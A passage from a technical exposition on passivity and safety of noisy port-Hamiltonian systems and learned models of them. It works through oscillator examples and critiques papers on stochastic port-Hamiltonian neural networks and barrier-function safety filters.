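Few machines have noise that leaves their speed unchanged. An ordinary random force along the direction of motion changes the speed, which rules out pathwise passivity. Designers can usually hope for passivity only in expectation, and even that may fail.

### Noise that never stops

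Return to the mass, spring and damper, and add a random force of constant strength s:

dq = (p/m) dt

dp = (−kq − cp/m + u) dt + s dW.

The stored energy is H = p²/(2m) + ½kq², and with v = p/m the balance is

LH = s²/(2m) − cv².

When the speed is below s/√(2mc), the noise adds more energy on average than the damper removes, so passivity in expectation fails for this H no matter how strong the damper is.

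No storage function with a lower bound makes the oscillator passive in expectation. If m = k = s = 1 and c = 0.5 in SI units, and a second damper of 0.5 N·s/m, such as a vibration-powered generator, is connected to the port, the mean squared velocity settles at 0.5 m²/s². The second damper then receives an average of 0.25 W from the noise for as long as the noise continues, so the expected energy extracted grows without limit. If the oscillator were passive in expectation with such a storage function, that energy would be bounded.

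The energy still rarely gets large. Without the second damper, the probability density of the state settles to a multiple of exp(−2cH/s²), which for these numbers is e^(−H). The energy then has an exponential distribution with mean s²/(2c) = 1 J. It exceeds 5 J about 0.7% of the time and 20 J about two billionths of the time.

The oscillator nevertheless crosses every energy level eventually, with probability one. It keeps returning to ordinary states, and each time a run of pushes from the noise has some small chance of taking it to any given level. Its energy therefore has no permanent upper limit like the one the passivity inequality gives an undisturbed machine.

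### Noise that stops at rest

Now let the noise be proportional to momentum, replacing s dW with sp dW. The damper then behaves as if its coefficient fluctuated randomly about c. The energy balance becomes

LH = (p²/m)(s²/2 − c/m),

so the oscillator is passive in expectation exactly when s² ≤ 2c/m. With a mass of 1 kg and a damper of 0.5 N·s/m, s can be at most 1. Ackermann and colleagues use this oscillator as an example and note that the same condition appears in earlier work on mean-square stability.

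This threshold is the same as for the sideways force, but now ∇Hᵀσ = sp²/m, which is zero only at rest. The oscillator is therefore pathwise passive only if s = 0.

The mean energy can differ greatly from the energy of a typical path. Suppose the mass slides without a spring and s is at its limit of 1. The mean energy then stays constant, but the momentum is p(0)e^(W(t)−t), so after five seconds the median energy has fallen to about 0.005% of its initial value. A few rare paths with very high energy keep the mean constant.

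Ackermann and colleagues turn the condition into a stochastic port-Hamiltonian form for linear systems. They add a damping term to R that exactly offsets the Itô correction, so any linear system written this way is passive in expectation. For the oscillator, this means writing the damping as c = c′ + ½ms² with c′ ≥ 0. They also prove that an observable linear system can be written in this form if it is passive in expectation with any storage function that has a lower bound. A system is observable if every non-zero starting state eventually produces some output. These theorems assume noise that depends linearly on the state and input, so they do not cover the constant random force.

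Joining two such systems so that no power is created also gives a system of the same form. The paper's example connects a noisy oscillator to a noisy electrical circuit in this way. Di Persio, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for nonlinear systems, assuming that the noises in the two parts are uncorrelated. This assumption seems unnecessary when each part keeps its own noise coefficients, because the joint energy H₁ + H₂ has no mixed second derivatives across the two parts, so correlations between them do not enter the Itô correction. A passive learned controller can therefore be joined to a noisy machine without losing passivity in expectation, provided the machine is itself passive in expectation.

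### Itô and Stratonovich noise

The threshold s² ≤ 2c/m depends on which state is used to calculate the strength of the noise during each short time step. The Itô convention uses the state at the start of the step. The Stratonovich convention averages the values at the start and end.

Cordoni, Di Persio and Muradore (2019), in *Stochastic port-Hamiltonian systems*, explain the uses of each convention. Stratonovich calculus obeys the ordinary chain rule, which suits the geometry of port-Hamiltonian systems. Itô's noise term has mean zero, which makes averages easier to calculate. Changing the drift converts an equation from one form to the other.

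In Stratonovich form, the energy balance contains no visible correction:

dH = [yᵀu − ∇HᵀR∇H] dt + ∇Hᵀσ ∘ dW,

where the circle marks the convention. It looks like the ordinary balance plus harmless fluctuations, but here the last term does not generally average to zero. Di Persio and colleagues therefore convert to Itô form before testing for passivity in expectation.

For the oscillator with noise sp, the conversion adds ½s²p to the drift, a push in the direction of motion. The condition becomes s² ≤ c/m, so the limit on s² is half its Itô value. With m = 1 and c = 0.5, the largest permissible s falls from 1 to about 0.71. A model with s = 0.8 would therefore pass if dW is read as Itô and fail if it is read as Stratonovich. The difference is greater for the sideways force, which in Stratonovich form leaves the energy unchanged at any strength, so the mass is pathwise passive even without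 a damper.

The choice between the Itô and Stratonovich forms should depend on the source of the noise. A physical disturbance that varies smoothly but very fast usually leads to the Stratonovich form. If a computer reads the state, draws a random number and holds the resulting force until the next step, Itô is the natural model. The two forms agree when the noise has constant strength.

### From an average to a probability

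A person standing next to a robot is exposed to a single path. An expectation guarantee covers the average over many paths, so it limits what can happen on any one of them only with a certain probability.

Suppose the input is zero, H is never negative and LH ≤ 0. Ackermann and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, the energy is then a supermartingale. Now imagine stopping the clock when the energy first reaches some level λ. The mean energy at the moment of stopping is still at most H(0). It is also at least λ times the probability of having reached λ, since the remaining paths cannot contribute a negative amount. Hence

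P(energy ever reaches λ) ≤ H(0)/λ.

LH ≤ 0 alone gives no better bound, because for the sliding mass with s at its limit, the probability that H ever reaches λ is exactly H(0)/λ.

Suppose the energy limit is the 0.03 J from the collision example. A machine that starts with 0.01 J and is pathwise passive never exceeds 0.01 J without input. If it is only passive in expectation, the chance that it reaches 0.03 J can be as high as one in three. To lower that bound to one in a million, the machine would have to start with at most 0.00000003 J, the kinetic energy of 1 kg moving at a quarter of a millimetre per second.

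If the system has an input, the energy supplied through it must also be limited. If an energy tank ensures that the motors never do more than E₀ of net work on any path, and nothing else supplies energy, the bound becomes (H(0) + E₀)/λ. A 1 J tank therefore gives no useful protection against reaching 1 J.

When the noise adds energy at an average rate of up to c₀, so that LH ≤ c₀, the same argument works over a limited time T:

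P(energy reaches λ by time T) ≤ (H(0) + c₀T)/λ.

For the oscillator with constant noise, c₀ is s²/(2m), or 0.5 W with the numbers above. If the oscillator starts from rest, the probability that its energy reaches 20 J within ten seconds is at most 5/20, or 25%.

The true probability is far smaller. Applying Itô's formula to e^H instead of H gives an average growth rate of

e^H(½ − ½v² + ½v²) = ½e^H.

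The three terms come from the noise power, the damper and the curvature of the exponential. So e^(H − t/2) is a supermartingale that starts at 1. If the energy H reaches 20 J within ten seconds, the supermartingale reaches at least e^15, and the probability of that is at most e^(−15), about one in three million.

The simple bound is loose because it includes all the energy that noise could add but none of the energy that the damper removes, which increases with speed. This makes the bound useless over long periods. For the 2 kg mass with a random motor error of 1 N, the bound on the probability of reaching 0.03 J rises to 100% after two minutes. But with the original damper of 4 N·s/m, the mean energy settles at 0.000125 J, and the share of time spent above 0.03 J is negligible. This machine fails the test for passivity in expectation, but it is much less likely to be dangerous than some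 machines that pass.

### Passivity only far from the target

One response is to require the inequality only where the machine has enough energy for its dissipation to outweigh the noise. Cordoni, Di Persio and Muradore (2022), in *Weak energy shaping for stochastic controlled port–Hamiltonian systems*, call a system "ultimately stochastic passive" if LH ≤ 0 at every state x farther than some distance C from the target x*. The strict version requires LH ≤ −δ|x − x*|² there, for some δ > 0.

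They state that a system with a quadratic H and constant noise in every direction is never passive in expectation but always ultimately passive. Ultimate passivity requires R to be positive definite, so that every coordinate loses energy, but a mechanical damper acts only on the momentum. For the oscillator, LH equals s²/(2m) whenever the mass is momentarily still, however far the spring is stretched, so no distance C is large enough to make the oscillator ultimately passive.

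A modified function can repair this. With m = k = s = 1 and c = 0.5, let V = H + 0.2qp. Its average rate of change without input is

0.5 − 0.3p² − 0.2q² − 0.1qp,

which is negative at every point more than about 1.7 from the origin. But the input now enters through the product u(p + 0.2q), which is not the power at the port. Like a learned supply rate, the repaired function therefore covers only the oscillator by itself.

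The meaning of "passive" varies between papers, and "weak passivity" has two meanings. Di Persio and colleagues use it for passivity in expectation. According to Cordoni and colleagues, Fang and Gao introduced the same phrase in 2016 for passivity outside a ball around the target.

| Property | Ackermann and colleagues | Cordoni and colleagues (2022) | Di Persio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
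| Holds on every path | Passive | – | Strongly passive |
| Holds on average | Stochastically passive | Passive | Weakly passive |
| Holds only far from the target | – | Ultimately stochastic passive | – |

A theorem about a "weakly passive" system may therefore permit the mean energy to rise near the target, or it may forbid it.

### Shaping a distribution

Noise also changes the goal of energy shaping. Earlier methods for noisy systems were designed to bring the state to rest at a target, which is possible only if the noise vanishes there. In this setting, the controller can change the energy function but not the noise, so it cannot bring the state to rest at most targets. Cordoni and colleagues instead aim for a stationary distribution concentrated around the target, so the state keeps moving randomly but its probability distribution no longer changes with time.

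They prove that a strictly ultimately passive system has exactly one such distribution and approaches it from any starting state, if the noise can spread the state in every direction. Noise that enters only through the force can still do this, because random changes in velocity soon cause random changes in position.

The strict condition is necessary because LH ≤ 0 outside some region does not guarantee a stationary distribution. For example, a position driven by noise alone, with H = |x| rounded off near zero, satisfies LH = 0 outside a small interval, but its typical distance from the origin grows like √t. If the average energy instead falls at a rate of at least ε outside some region, the mean time to return to that region is at most H(0)/ε, where H(0) is the initial energy. For the oscillator, the modified function V falls on average by at least 0.5 per second beyond a distance of 2.4,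 so the mean return time from V = 10 is at most 20 seconds.

A stationary distribution may still be too wide to be useful. Take the pendulum whose controller makes gravity appear to point upwards, with a damping gain of 1 N·m·s/rad and a random torque of strength 1. Near the top, the shaped energy acts like a spring of stiffness K = 9.81 N·m/rad, and the variance of the angle is roughly

s²/(2dK),

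where d is the damping gain. This gives a standard deviation of about 13°. Quadrupling the damping halves it. As the noise becomes weaker, the distribution narrows towards the resting point of the machine without noise.

In their inverted pendulum example, Cordoni and colleagues add unit noise to both the angle and the velocity, cancel gravity, and apply a virtual spring and damper of strength 1. The stationary distribution they give has an angular variance of 1, but solving the equations for the variances gives 1.5, or a standard deviation of about 70°. In a second design, they leave gravity in place and choose the spring's anchor so that the slope of the density is zero at the target. But when the target is the upright position, a spring of stiffness 1 cannot overcome gravity's 9.81, so the shaped energy has a peak there and the pendulum tends to fall away from it.

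Cordoni and colleagues also extend a method in which the controller has its own state z and the interconnection ties z to the machine's state through a conserved quantity called a Casimir function. An earlier method required this quantity to stay constant on every path and the controller to share the machine's noise, which is rarely realistic. Their method requires only the quantity's mean to stay constant, but their derivation then treats the relation between the two states as if it held on each path. In their pendulum, a controller that integrates the velocity to track the angle satisfies the condition on the mean. But the noise on the angle never appears in the measured velocity, so after 100 seconds the tracking error has a standard deviation of 10 radians.

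## A learned model of a noisy system

Engineers seldom know how strong the noise on a machine is or how it varies with the state, so they may want to learn it from recordings along with the equations of motion. Suppose the true drift differs from the learned drift by δ and the true noise has strength σ. On the real machine, the learned energy Ĥ then changes at the average rate

ŷᵀu − ∇ĤᵀR̂∇Ĥ + ∇Ĥᵀδ + ½Tr(σσᵀ∇²Ĥ).

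The learned dissipation now has to cover both the model error and the Itô correction. The correction depends on the true σ, so a model that underestimates the noise can pass a passivity test that the machine would fail. For the oscillator with noise proportional to momentum, a mass of 1 kg and a damper of 0.5 N·s/m, the noise strength s had a limit of 1. A model with s = 0.98 would be passive in expectation even if the true value were 1.02 and the machine were not passive.

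Di Persio, Ehrhardt and Outaleb (2026), in *Stochastic Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, learn models of this kind, in which noise acts on the machine itself. *Port-Hamiltonian neural networks with output error noise models* instead covers noise in the measurements.

### What holds by construction

The model is

dx = ([Ĵ − R̂]∇Ĥ + gu) dt + σ̂ dW,

where networks produce Ĥ, Ĵ, R̂ and σ̂, and the designer supplies g. As in the noise-free models, Ĵ = A − Aᵀ and R̂ = DᵀD, so Ĵ is skew-symmetric and R̂ positive semidefinite for all weights. The noise strength σ̂ has no constraint.

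Passivity in expectation depends on the noise surplus, the average power that the noise adds minus the power that the system dissipates:

r̂(x) = ½Tr(σ̂σ̂ᵀ∇²Ĥ) − ∇ĤᵀR̂∇Ĥ.

r̂ must not be positive at any state. Nothing in the architecture links σ̂ to R̂, so r̂ can have either sign, before or after training.

A designer could add such a link for some kinds of noise. If σ̂ has the form S∇Ĥ for some matrix S, adding ½Sᵀ∇²ĤS to R̂ cancels the Itô correction exactly. This extends the damping term that Ackermann and colleagues use for linear systems. But such noise vanishes where the energy is at a minimum, so it cannot represent a vibrating floor that shakes a machine at rest. The oscillator with a constant random force is not passive in expectation for any storage function with a lower bound, so a model that is always passive cannot represent that noise correctly.

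The energy network in the paper's experiments has two hidden layers of 64 tanh units. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, Ĥ has both a lower and an upper bound. Because of the upper bound, Ĥ flattens out far from the data, and a limit on Ĥ does not necessarily confine the state.

### A passivity inequality with a leak

The paper's main passivity result covers a compact set K, a closed region of limited size. Suppose the true system's noise surplus is at most c₀ everywhere in K, where c₀ is zero or positive. For any ε > 0, sufficiently accurate networks have a noise surplus of at most c₀ + ε in K, and their mean energy satisfies

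E[Ĥ(x(t∧τ))] ≤ Ĥ(x₀) + E∫₀^(t∧τ) ŷᵀu ds + (c₀ + ε)t.

Here τ is the moment when the learned trajectory first leaves K, and t∧τ is the earlier of t and τ. The inequality therefore includes the energy at the moment of exit but nothing that happens afterwards.

The last term lets the mean energy grow by up to c₀ + ε joules per second even when no one supplies energy. For the oscillator with a constant random force, where m = k = s = 1 and c = 0.5, c₀ is 0.5 W. If ε is 0.01 W and the oscillator starts from rest, the bound allows a mean energy of 30.6 J after one minute, while the true mean settles at 1 J. Di Persio and colleagues therefore present the result as a bound for a fixed period of operation.

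The result does not give the probability that the trajectory leaves K. If Ĥ is never negative and K is the set of states below some energy level, the earlier bound on the probability of reaching that level applies, with c₀ + ε in place of c₀.

### Why the curvature of the energy matters

A model of a noise-free system needs an accurate gradient ∇Ĥ, because the gradient appears in the equations of motion. With noise, the second derivatives of Ĥ matter too, because the Itô correction depends on them. A network that closely matches the values of H can still have large errors in its second derivatives.

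For example, suppose the true energy of a 1 kg mass is ½p² and the network adds a ripple of 0.001 sin(100p). The learned energy is off by at most 0.001 J and its slope by at most 0.1 m/s, but its second derivative varies between −9 and 11 when it should be 1. For a random force of strength 1, the noise power computed from the model therefore ranges from −4.5 W to 5.5 W, depending on the momentum, instead of the true 0.5 W.

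The theorem therefore requires networks that approximate H and its first and second derivatives. Such networks exist if their activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is smooth enough, as tanh is. The ReLU function consists of two straight pieces, so an energy network built from it has zero curvature almost everywhere and would make noise appear to add no energy.

Training may not find these networks, even though they exist. All three training losses in the paper compare rates of change, which depend on the slope of Ĥ, and none measures its curvature.

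### Two ways to remove the leak

One variant of the theorem assumes that the true noise surplus is at most −δ throughout K, where δ > 0 is here a fixed margin, not the model error. Networks that keep the error in the surplus below δ/2 then satisfy the passivity inequality without a leak, but still only until the trajectory leaves K.

In mechanical systems, this condition excludes every state with zero velocity from K. A damper dissipates no energy when the machine is still, and the Itô correction from a random force is never negative, so the surplus at rest is zero or positive. An oscillator stops twice in every cycle, so it would soon have to leave K.

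A second variant drops the region. It requires Ĥ to be smooth and r̂ ≤ 0 at every state. The mean of |Ĥ| and the expected integrals of |ŷᵀu| and |∇Ĥᵀσ̂|² must also be finite. These conditions concern the learned functions, so in principle an engineer could check them without knowing the true system. But the check would have to cover an unbounded space, most of it far from any training data.

### Testing the approximation theorem

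The approximation theorem applies when the true system has port-Hamiltonian form with a positive semidefinite R. For any tolerance and any failure probability, there are networks whose trajectories stay within the tolerance of the true ones until either leaves K, when the same random path drives both. The probability that this fails is at most the chosen one.

The proof limits the probability that the trajectories differ by more than e at some time up to T:

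P ≤ (4T² + 16T) · exp((4T + 16)L²T) · (C₁η)²/e².

η is the largest error in the learned functions. C₁ depends on the size of the true functions in K and is at least 2. L bounds how quickly the drift and the noise strength change from one state to another. The table shows how small C₁η must be for a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5% when L = 1.

The last column gives a direct calculation for one system with L = 1, an undamped oscillator with m = k = 1 and a random force of constant strength. If the model has the right noise strength, the noise cancels when the model's trajectory is subtracted from the system's. The undamped motion only rotates the difference between the two trajectories, so a drift error of at most α separates them by at most αT.

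| Time T | C₁η required by the theorem | Drift error that suffices for the oscillator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹²⁵ | 0.01 |
| 20 | about 10⁻⁴²⁰ | 0.005 |

At T = 1, the required accuracy is already close to the rounding error of the single-precision arithmetic that most neural networks use. At T = 10, it is over 100 orders of magnitude finer than double precision.

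The bound is sufficient but not necessary. Its exponential comes from Grönwall's inequality, which covers the worst case, where errors grow at the fastest rate L allows. The oscillator doesn't amplify errors, so a model with 1% error can remain useful for ten seconds. In a chaotic system, some exponential growth would be unavoidable.

The theorem also does not specify a network size, an amount of data or a training method. It shows that the architecture can represent a good model, but showing that a particular trained model is good requires separate evidence.

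### Experiments on three oscillators

Di Persio and colleagues trained their networks on simulations of a mass on a spring, a Duffing oscillator and a Van der Pol oscillator. The Duffing oscillator has two resting positions, at q = 1 and q = −1, with a hump in the potential between them. The simulations used the Euler–Maruyama method, which at each step of length h adds to the state the drift times h and a random number times σ√h. The paper does not report the noise strengths, the amount of data, the step length or the number of training runs.

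Noise makes it hard to read the drift from a recording. Dividing the change over one step by h leaves random scatter of about σ/√h, so with σ = 0.1 and h = 0.01 the scatter is about 1, often as large as the drift itself. The researchers compared three ways of dealing with this:

- fitting the model to the raw changes, so that the scatter averages out over the whole data set;
- averaging the changes from nearby states before fitting;
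- learning σ̂ as well, and maximising the likelihood of the recorded changes under the Euler–Maruyama formula.

The likelihood method has an advantage in this test if the recordings keep every simulation step, because its formula is then exact for the data. For a real machine, the formula would be an approximation.

The baseline was a plain neural network that predicts the drift without an energy function. The table shows mean absolute errors over 20 time units.

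| Model | Mass–spring, position | Mass–spring, energy | Duffing, position | Duffing, energy | Van der Pol, position | Van der Pol, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.259 | 0.557 | 0.331 | 0.083 | 0.247 | 0.349 |
| Raw changes | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.053 |
| Averaged changes | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Likelihood | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.023 |

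The structured models do much better in every column. On the mass and spring, the model fitted to raw changes has a mean squared drift error only 26% lower than the plain network's, but its position error is a quarter as large. Its drift errors do not accumulate into a steady loss of energy.

Some of the advantage comes from information the plain network lacked. The researchers supplied the correct J, and for the Van der Pol oscillator they also fixed H. With J fixed and no damping in the model, a noise-free prediction conserves the learned energy exactly, whatever the network has learned. The paper includes no ablation that removes the constraints on J and R one at a time, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes. The differences between the three losses are also hard to interpret without repeated training runs.

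The errors in the table describe noise-free trajectories, so they do not test the learned noise, the mean energy or passivity in expectation. The noise-free reference may also penalise the plain network unfairly. In the mass–spring simulation, the noise pushes the state along curves of constant energy, and the Itô drift contains a small inward pull that offsets the energy the noise would otherwise add. A network that learned this drift correctly would therefore lose energy in a noise-free run. The plain network did lose energy steadily, which counted as error because the reference energy was constant. The share of its error that this explains depends on the noise strength.

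The Duffing test is also inconsistent with the paper's plots. The paper reports errors for a trajectory starting at position 1 and momentum 0, where a noise-free Duffing oscillator stays at rest, but the plots show the true system tracing a closed orbit.

None of the three systems satisfies the condition for removing the leak. The noise surplus is zero for the mass and spring. For the Duffing oscillator with noise of strength σ on both position and momentum, the surplus is 1.5σ²q², so noise adds energy on average almost everywhere.

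### A passive model of an oscillator that feeds itself

The Van der Pol oscillator is a poor fit for a passive model even without noise. Its equations are

ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = μ(1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁,

with μ > 0. For the storage function that the researchers chose, H = ½(x₁² + x₂²), the energy changes at the rate

dH/dt = μ(1 − x₁²)x₂².

This is positive whenever |x₁| < 1 and the oscillator is moving. Over a cycle, small oscillations therefore gain energy and large ones lose it, until the motion settles into a steady oscillation in which x₁ peaks at about 2. In port-Hamiltonian form, the only non-zero entry of R is μ(x₁² − 1), which is negative for |x₁| < 1. R̂ = DᵀD cannot produce a negative entry there, and the approximation theorem does not cover the system.

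The reported starting point has an energy of 0.5. In a noise-free run, the energy of a model with this H and a positive semidefinite R̂ could never exceed 0.5, but the true energy is about 2 when x₁ peaks. The structured models reproduced the cycle with mean energy errors of 0.018 to 0.053. This accuracy required a learned R̂ that could become negative, so the models were not passive.

Choosing another H does not make the oscillator passive at a port where an outside force acts on the velocity x₂. With μ = 1 and a damper of strength 0.5 at the port, the oscillation continues at a smaller amplitude and delivers an average of about 0.5 W to the damper for as long as it runs. Unlimited energy can therefore leave through the port, so the oscillator is not passive with any storage function that has a lower bound. A function that is lowest on the cycle and has a peak at the origin falls along every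 free motion, but it is not stored energy, and the power at the port does not limit its growth.

A physical Van der Pol circuit has a power supply, such as a battery. A passive model of it would include the supply as a second port, and the passivity inequality would then limit the total energy from both ports. This certificate is sensible, but it does not make the oscillator passive towards an object it touches. Forcing R̂ to be positive semidefinite without adding the supply port would produce a passive model that predicts the swings will never grow.

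### Passivity as a training penalty

In the September 2025 version of *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Di Persio and colleagues also propose encouraging passivity by adding a term to the training loss that penalises noise that pushes the system across surfaces of constant energy. Alternatively, they suggest removing that part of the noise by projection. They claim that the remaining noise adds no energy on average.

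This claim is wrong for Itô noise. For example, the random sideways force on the sliding mass never pushes across those surfaces, but its Itô correction is positive. The projection would work if the model used Stratonovich noise.

In the corrected version of April 2026, Di Persio and colleagues define a penalty on the noise surplus itself:

L_pass = average over the data of [max(0, predicted energy growth − ŷᵀu)]².

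The supplied power also appears in the predicted growth, so it cancels and the penalty depends only on the state. If the penalty is zero at a state, the passivity condition holds there for every input.

No experiment in either version uses a passivity penalty. For a damped mass and spring, the researchers compare a loss that ignores noise with one that also matches the size of the random changes. For a three-joint robot arm and a noise-free Duffing oscillator, they use a loss that includes the true energy as a training target. These experiments test prediction and provide no evidence that the penalty produces a passive model.

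A penalty can reduce violations at the training states, but it seldom removes them completely, and it guarantees nothing between those states. An average squared surplus of 10⁻⁴ W² could mean a surplus of 0.01 W at every state or of 1 W at one state in 10,000. In the first case, the model could gain 36 J in an hour. In the second, the danger depends on how often the machine visits those states.

The penalty can also make a model less accurate. If the true machine has a positive noise surplus, the network can reduce the penalty by underestimating the noise, overestimating the damping or flattening the energy function. A large penalty weight then favours a model that looks safer than the machine is. *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2025) instead builds stability into the architecture of a noise-free model. This guarantees stability only for the model, and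 the machine itself may still be unstable.

After training with a penalty, an engineer could check r̂ over a whole region with the grid or solver methods used for learned storage functions. The check is harder here because r̂ contains second derivatives of a network, and the grid method also needs a bound on the third derivatives to limit how much r̂ changes between grid points.

Di Persio and colleagues propose Monte Carlo verification as future work, which means simulating many random trajectories and checking the inequality on them. A check based on average energies can be wrong when rare paths contribute much of the average. For the 1 kg sliding mass with a damper of 0.5 N·s/m and noise proportional to momentum, the mean energy nearly triples in five seconds when s is 1.1, slightly above the limit. Fewer than one path in a million contribute half of that mean, so the average over a thousand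 simulated runs would usually fall.

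## A limit placed on a learned energy function

Passivity limits how stored energy can change, but it does not say which states are allowed. A passive arm may still store too much energy or move into a wall. To rule out particular states, engineers use a control barrier function, a function h(x) that is non-negative at allowed states and negative elsewhere. A machine that starts in the allowed set stays there if its controller always satisfies

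dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = 10h per second. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. A safety filter enforces the inequality while the machine runs. It takes the command from any other controller, including a neural network, and replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the inequality.

### A cap on stored energy

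To keep the stored energy of a port-Hamiltonian system below E_max, let h(x) = E_max − H(x). Then dh/dt is −dH/dt, and inserting the energy balance gives

yᵀu ≤ α(E_max − H) + ∇HᵀR∇H.

The supplied power may exceed the dissipation only by an amount that shrinks to zero as H approaches the cap.

Suppose E_max is 1 J and α(h) = 10h for the 2 kg mass with its 50 N/m spring, 4 N·s/m damper and motor with F = 6v. At q = 0.1 m and v = 0.8 m/s, the mass and spring hold 0.89 J, so the filter limits the motor to 1.1 + 2.56 = 3.66 W. The motor would otherwise supply 3.84 W, so the filter reduces its force from 4.8 N to about 4.6 N. If the mass passes q = 0 at 1 m/s, the stored energy is at the 1 J cap. The filter then limits the motor to 4 W, the same power that the damper removes, so the swing stops growing.

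The barrier limits only the energy the machine stores, so the motor can replace friction losses indefinitely, whereas an energy tank would eventually disconnect it. However, the filter needs accurate values of H and the dissipation at every moment. If wear has reduced the damper to 2 N·s/m and the filter still uses 4, the energy can reach 1.25 J. The inequality also includes all the power entering through the port, so a person who pushes the mass can raise its energy above the cap unless the filter measures the push and makes the motor absorb the added power.

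Limits on position are harder to enforce. For the limit q ≥ −1 m, the obvious choice is h = q + 1, but then dh/dt = v, which contains no motor force for the filter to change. Singletary, Kolathaya and Ames proposed a remedy in 2021, which is to subtract the kinetic energy K:

h = c(q + 1) − K.

A mass moving along the edge of this allowed set loses c joules of kinetic energy for each metre it travels towards the limit, so c is the braking force in newtons. A small c makes the machine slow down early, and a large c requires a strong motor.

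### When the energy function comes from data

Both barriers depend on the value of an energy function that the designer may know only from data. In *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, Leung and Paré (2025) assume that J, R and g are known and learn H with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two states are correlated, and hence how smooth the function is likely to be. Combining this prior with recorded data gives a posterior in which H(x), at each state x, has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), which is usually smallest near the recorded states.

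When J and R are known, the motion determines the gradient of H, so the fitted energy function is unique up to a constant. Leung and Paré fix that constant by setting the energy at equilibrium to zero.

The filter uses a pessimistic estimate of the energy:

h = E_max − μ(x) − λσ(x), with λ = √(2 ln(1/η)).

Here η is the probability of error that the designer accepts. For η = 5%, λ is 2.45, and for η = 50%, it is 1.18. If σ is 0.05 J, a cap of 0.75 J on the true energy becomes a cap on the estimate μ of about 0.63 J for η = 5% and 0.69 J for η = 50%.

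This λ is enough for one state, but the guarantee requires H to lie within the band at every state at once. Leung and Paré suggest covering the region with a finite set of points. Dividing the 5% among 1,000 points raises λ to about 4.45. The designer must still allow for variation between the points.

The equations of motion are uncertain too, because they contain ∇H. The filter therefore considers an ellipsoid of possible drifts around the predicted drift μ_f, with covariance Σ_f, and requires

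∇hᵀμ_f + α(h) − λ_f|Σ_f^½∇h| + ∇hᵀgu ≥ 0.

The third term is the worst-case effect on h of any drift in the ellipsoid. Leung and Paré set λ_f with the same square-root formula. At any one point in the state space, a 5% error probability then gives an ellipsoid with 95% coverage if the system has two state variables, but only about 80% if it has four.

Let η_H and η_f be the error probabilities for the energy band and the drift. Under the main theorem, a machine that starts inside the tightened set stays within the true limits forever with probability at least 1 − (η_H + η_f). If each error probability is 5%, this lower bound is 90%.

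The theorem assumes that the filter can always find a suitable command, which is not true for an energy cap on an oscillator. At the leftmost and rightmost points of the tightened set's boundary, the motor force has no immediate effect on h, so the filter can only check that the machine is not moving outwards. But the velocity is ∂H/∂p, which is uncertain, and with equal error probabilities the ellipsoid generally includes velocities in both directions, so no command satisfies the inequality. Measuring the velocity or knowing the mass would remove this particular problem.

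### What the probability refers to

The 90% is a probability over energy functions, given the recorded data, so it does not mean that one run in ten fails. A particular machine has one energy function. If the credible sets contain it and its drift, the filter works on every run. If they don't, the machine may break the limit every time it starts from the same state. For a noise-driven oscillator, by contrast, the probability was over random paths, and each run was a new draw.

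The number also depends on the prior. Leung and Paré assume that the credible sets are calibrated, so the theorem does not cover errors from a kernel unsuited to the true energy function. Suppose a squared exponential kernel has a prior standard deviation of 0.1 J, and the nearest energy measurement is exact and 0.2 m away. If the kernel's length scale, the distance over which energy is assumed to vary, is 1 m, σ is 0.020 J. If the correct length scale is 0.2 m, σ should be 0.080 J, so the safety margin is only a quarter of what it should be. Leung and Paré fit the kernel's length scales to the same recordings, then compute the posterior as if those length scales were known.

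A rubber end stop that the machine never touched during recording is a worse case. With a stiffness of 5,000 N/m, it stores 1 J when compressed by 2 cm. A smooth kernel assigns very little probability to such an abrupt change in stiffness, and a smaller η barely helps because σ itself is wrong.

The experiments used a simulated oscillator with a mass of 2 kg, a spring of 0.5 N/m and no damper. The Gaussian process learned from 25 readings of position and momentum, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. The filter had to keep the position q above −1 m and the energy H below a cap. Without the filter, the original controller's force of 3cos(0.85t) broke both limits. The cap is 0.05 J in the text but 0.75 J in a figure caption. The larger value is more plausible, since a cap of 0.05 J would keep the mass within 0.45 m of the centre and make the position limit redundant.

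The filtered path stayed well inside the limits with η at 5% for both uncertainties, and came closer to them with η at 50% for both. At 50%, the theorem's guarantee is 1 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0, so that run shows how the filter behaved but carries no certificate. The filter also enforced a minimum energy of 0.05 J after training on 15 readings.

Leung and Paré then repeated the training with fresh noise across a grid of error probabilities, using 20 readings each time. Violations became more common as the total permitted error probability rose, and they depended more on η_H than on η_f. More training data reduced them. The trials vary the data for a single true H, whereas the theorem gives a probability over H for fixed data, so the two rates need not agree. The true energy was a smooth quadratic, which suits a smooth kernel, so the trials do not test what happens when the prior is wrong. Leung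 and Paré announce a second test on a two-link arm but present no results for it.

### One energy function for the dynamics and the barrier

Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, use a single learned energy function to predict the motion and to define the allowed set. Their model has port-Hamiltonian form in a latent state z, and a decoder turns z into predicted measurements. The energy is

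H(z) = ½|z|² − (learned terms that grow at most in proportion to |z|).

The quadratic term dominates far from the origin, so the set of states below any given energy level is bounded. The learned terms can still create several separate wells near the origin.

Around the bottom z* of a well, the barrier is h = ε − [H(z) − H(z*)], where ε is the height of the energy level above the bottom. Betteti and colleagues do not filter the input. They calculate how strong an input the model can tolerate without leaving the well. At the boundary, where h = 0, the power limit reduces to supplied power ≤ dissipation, and the supplied power is at most |y||u|. The tolerated input is therefore

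ρ = the smallest value of ∇HᵀR∇H/|y| on the boundary.

If the input never exceeds ρ, the model's state stays in the well forever.

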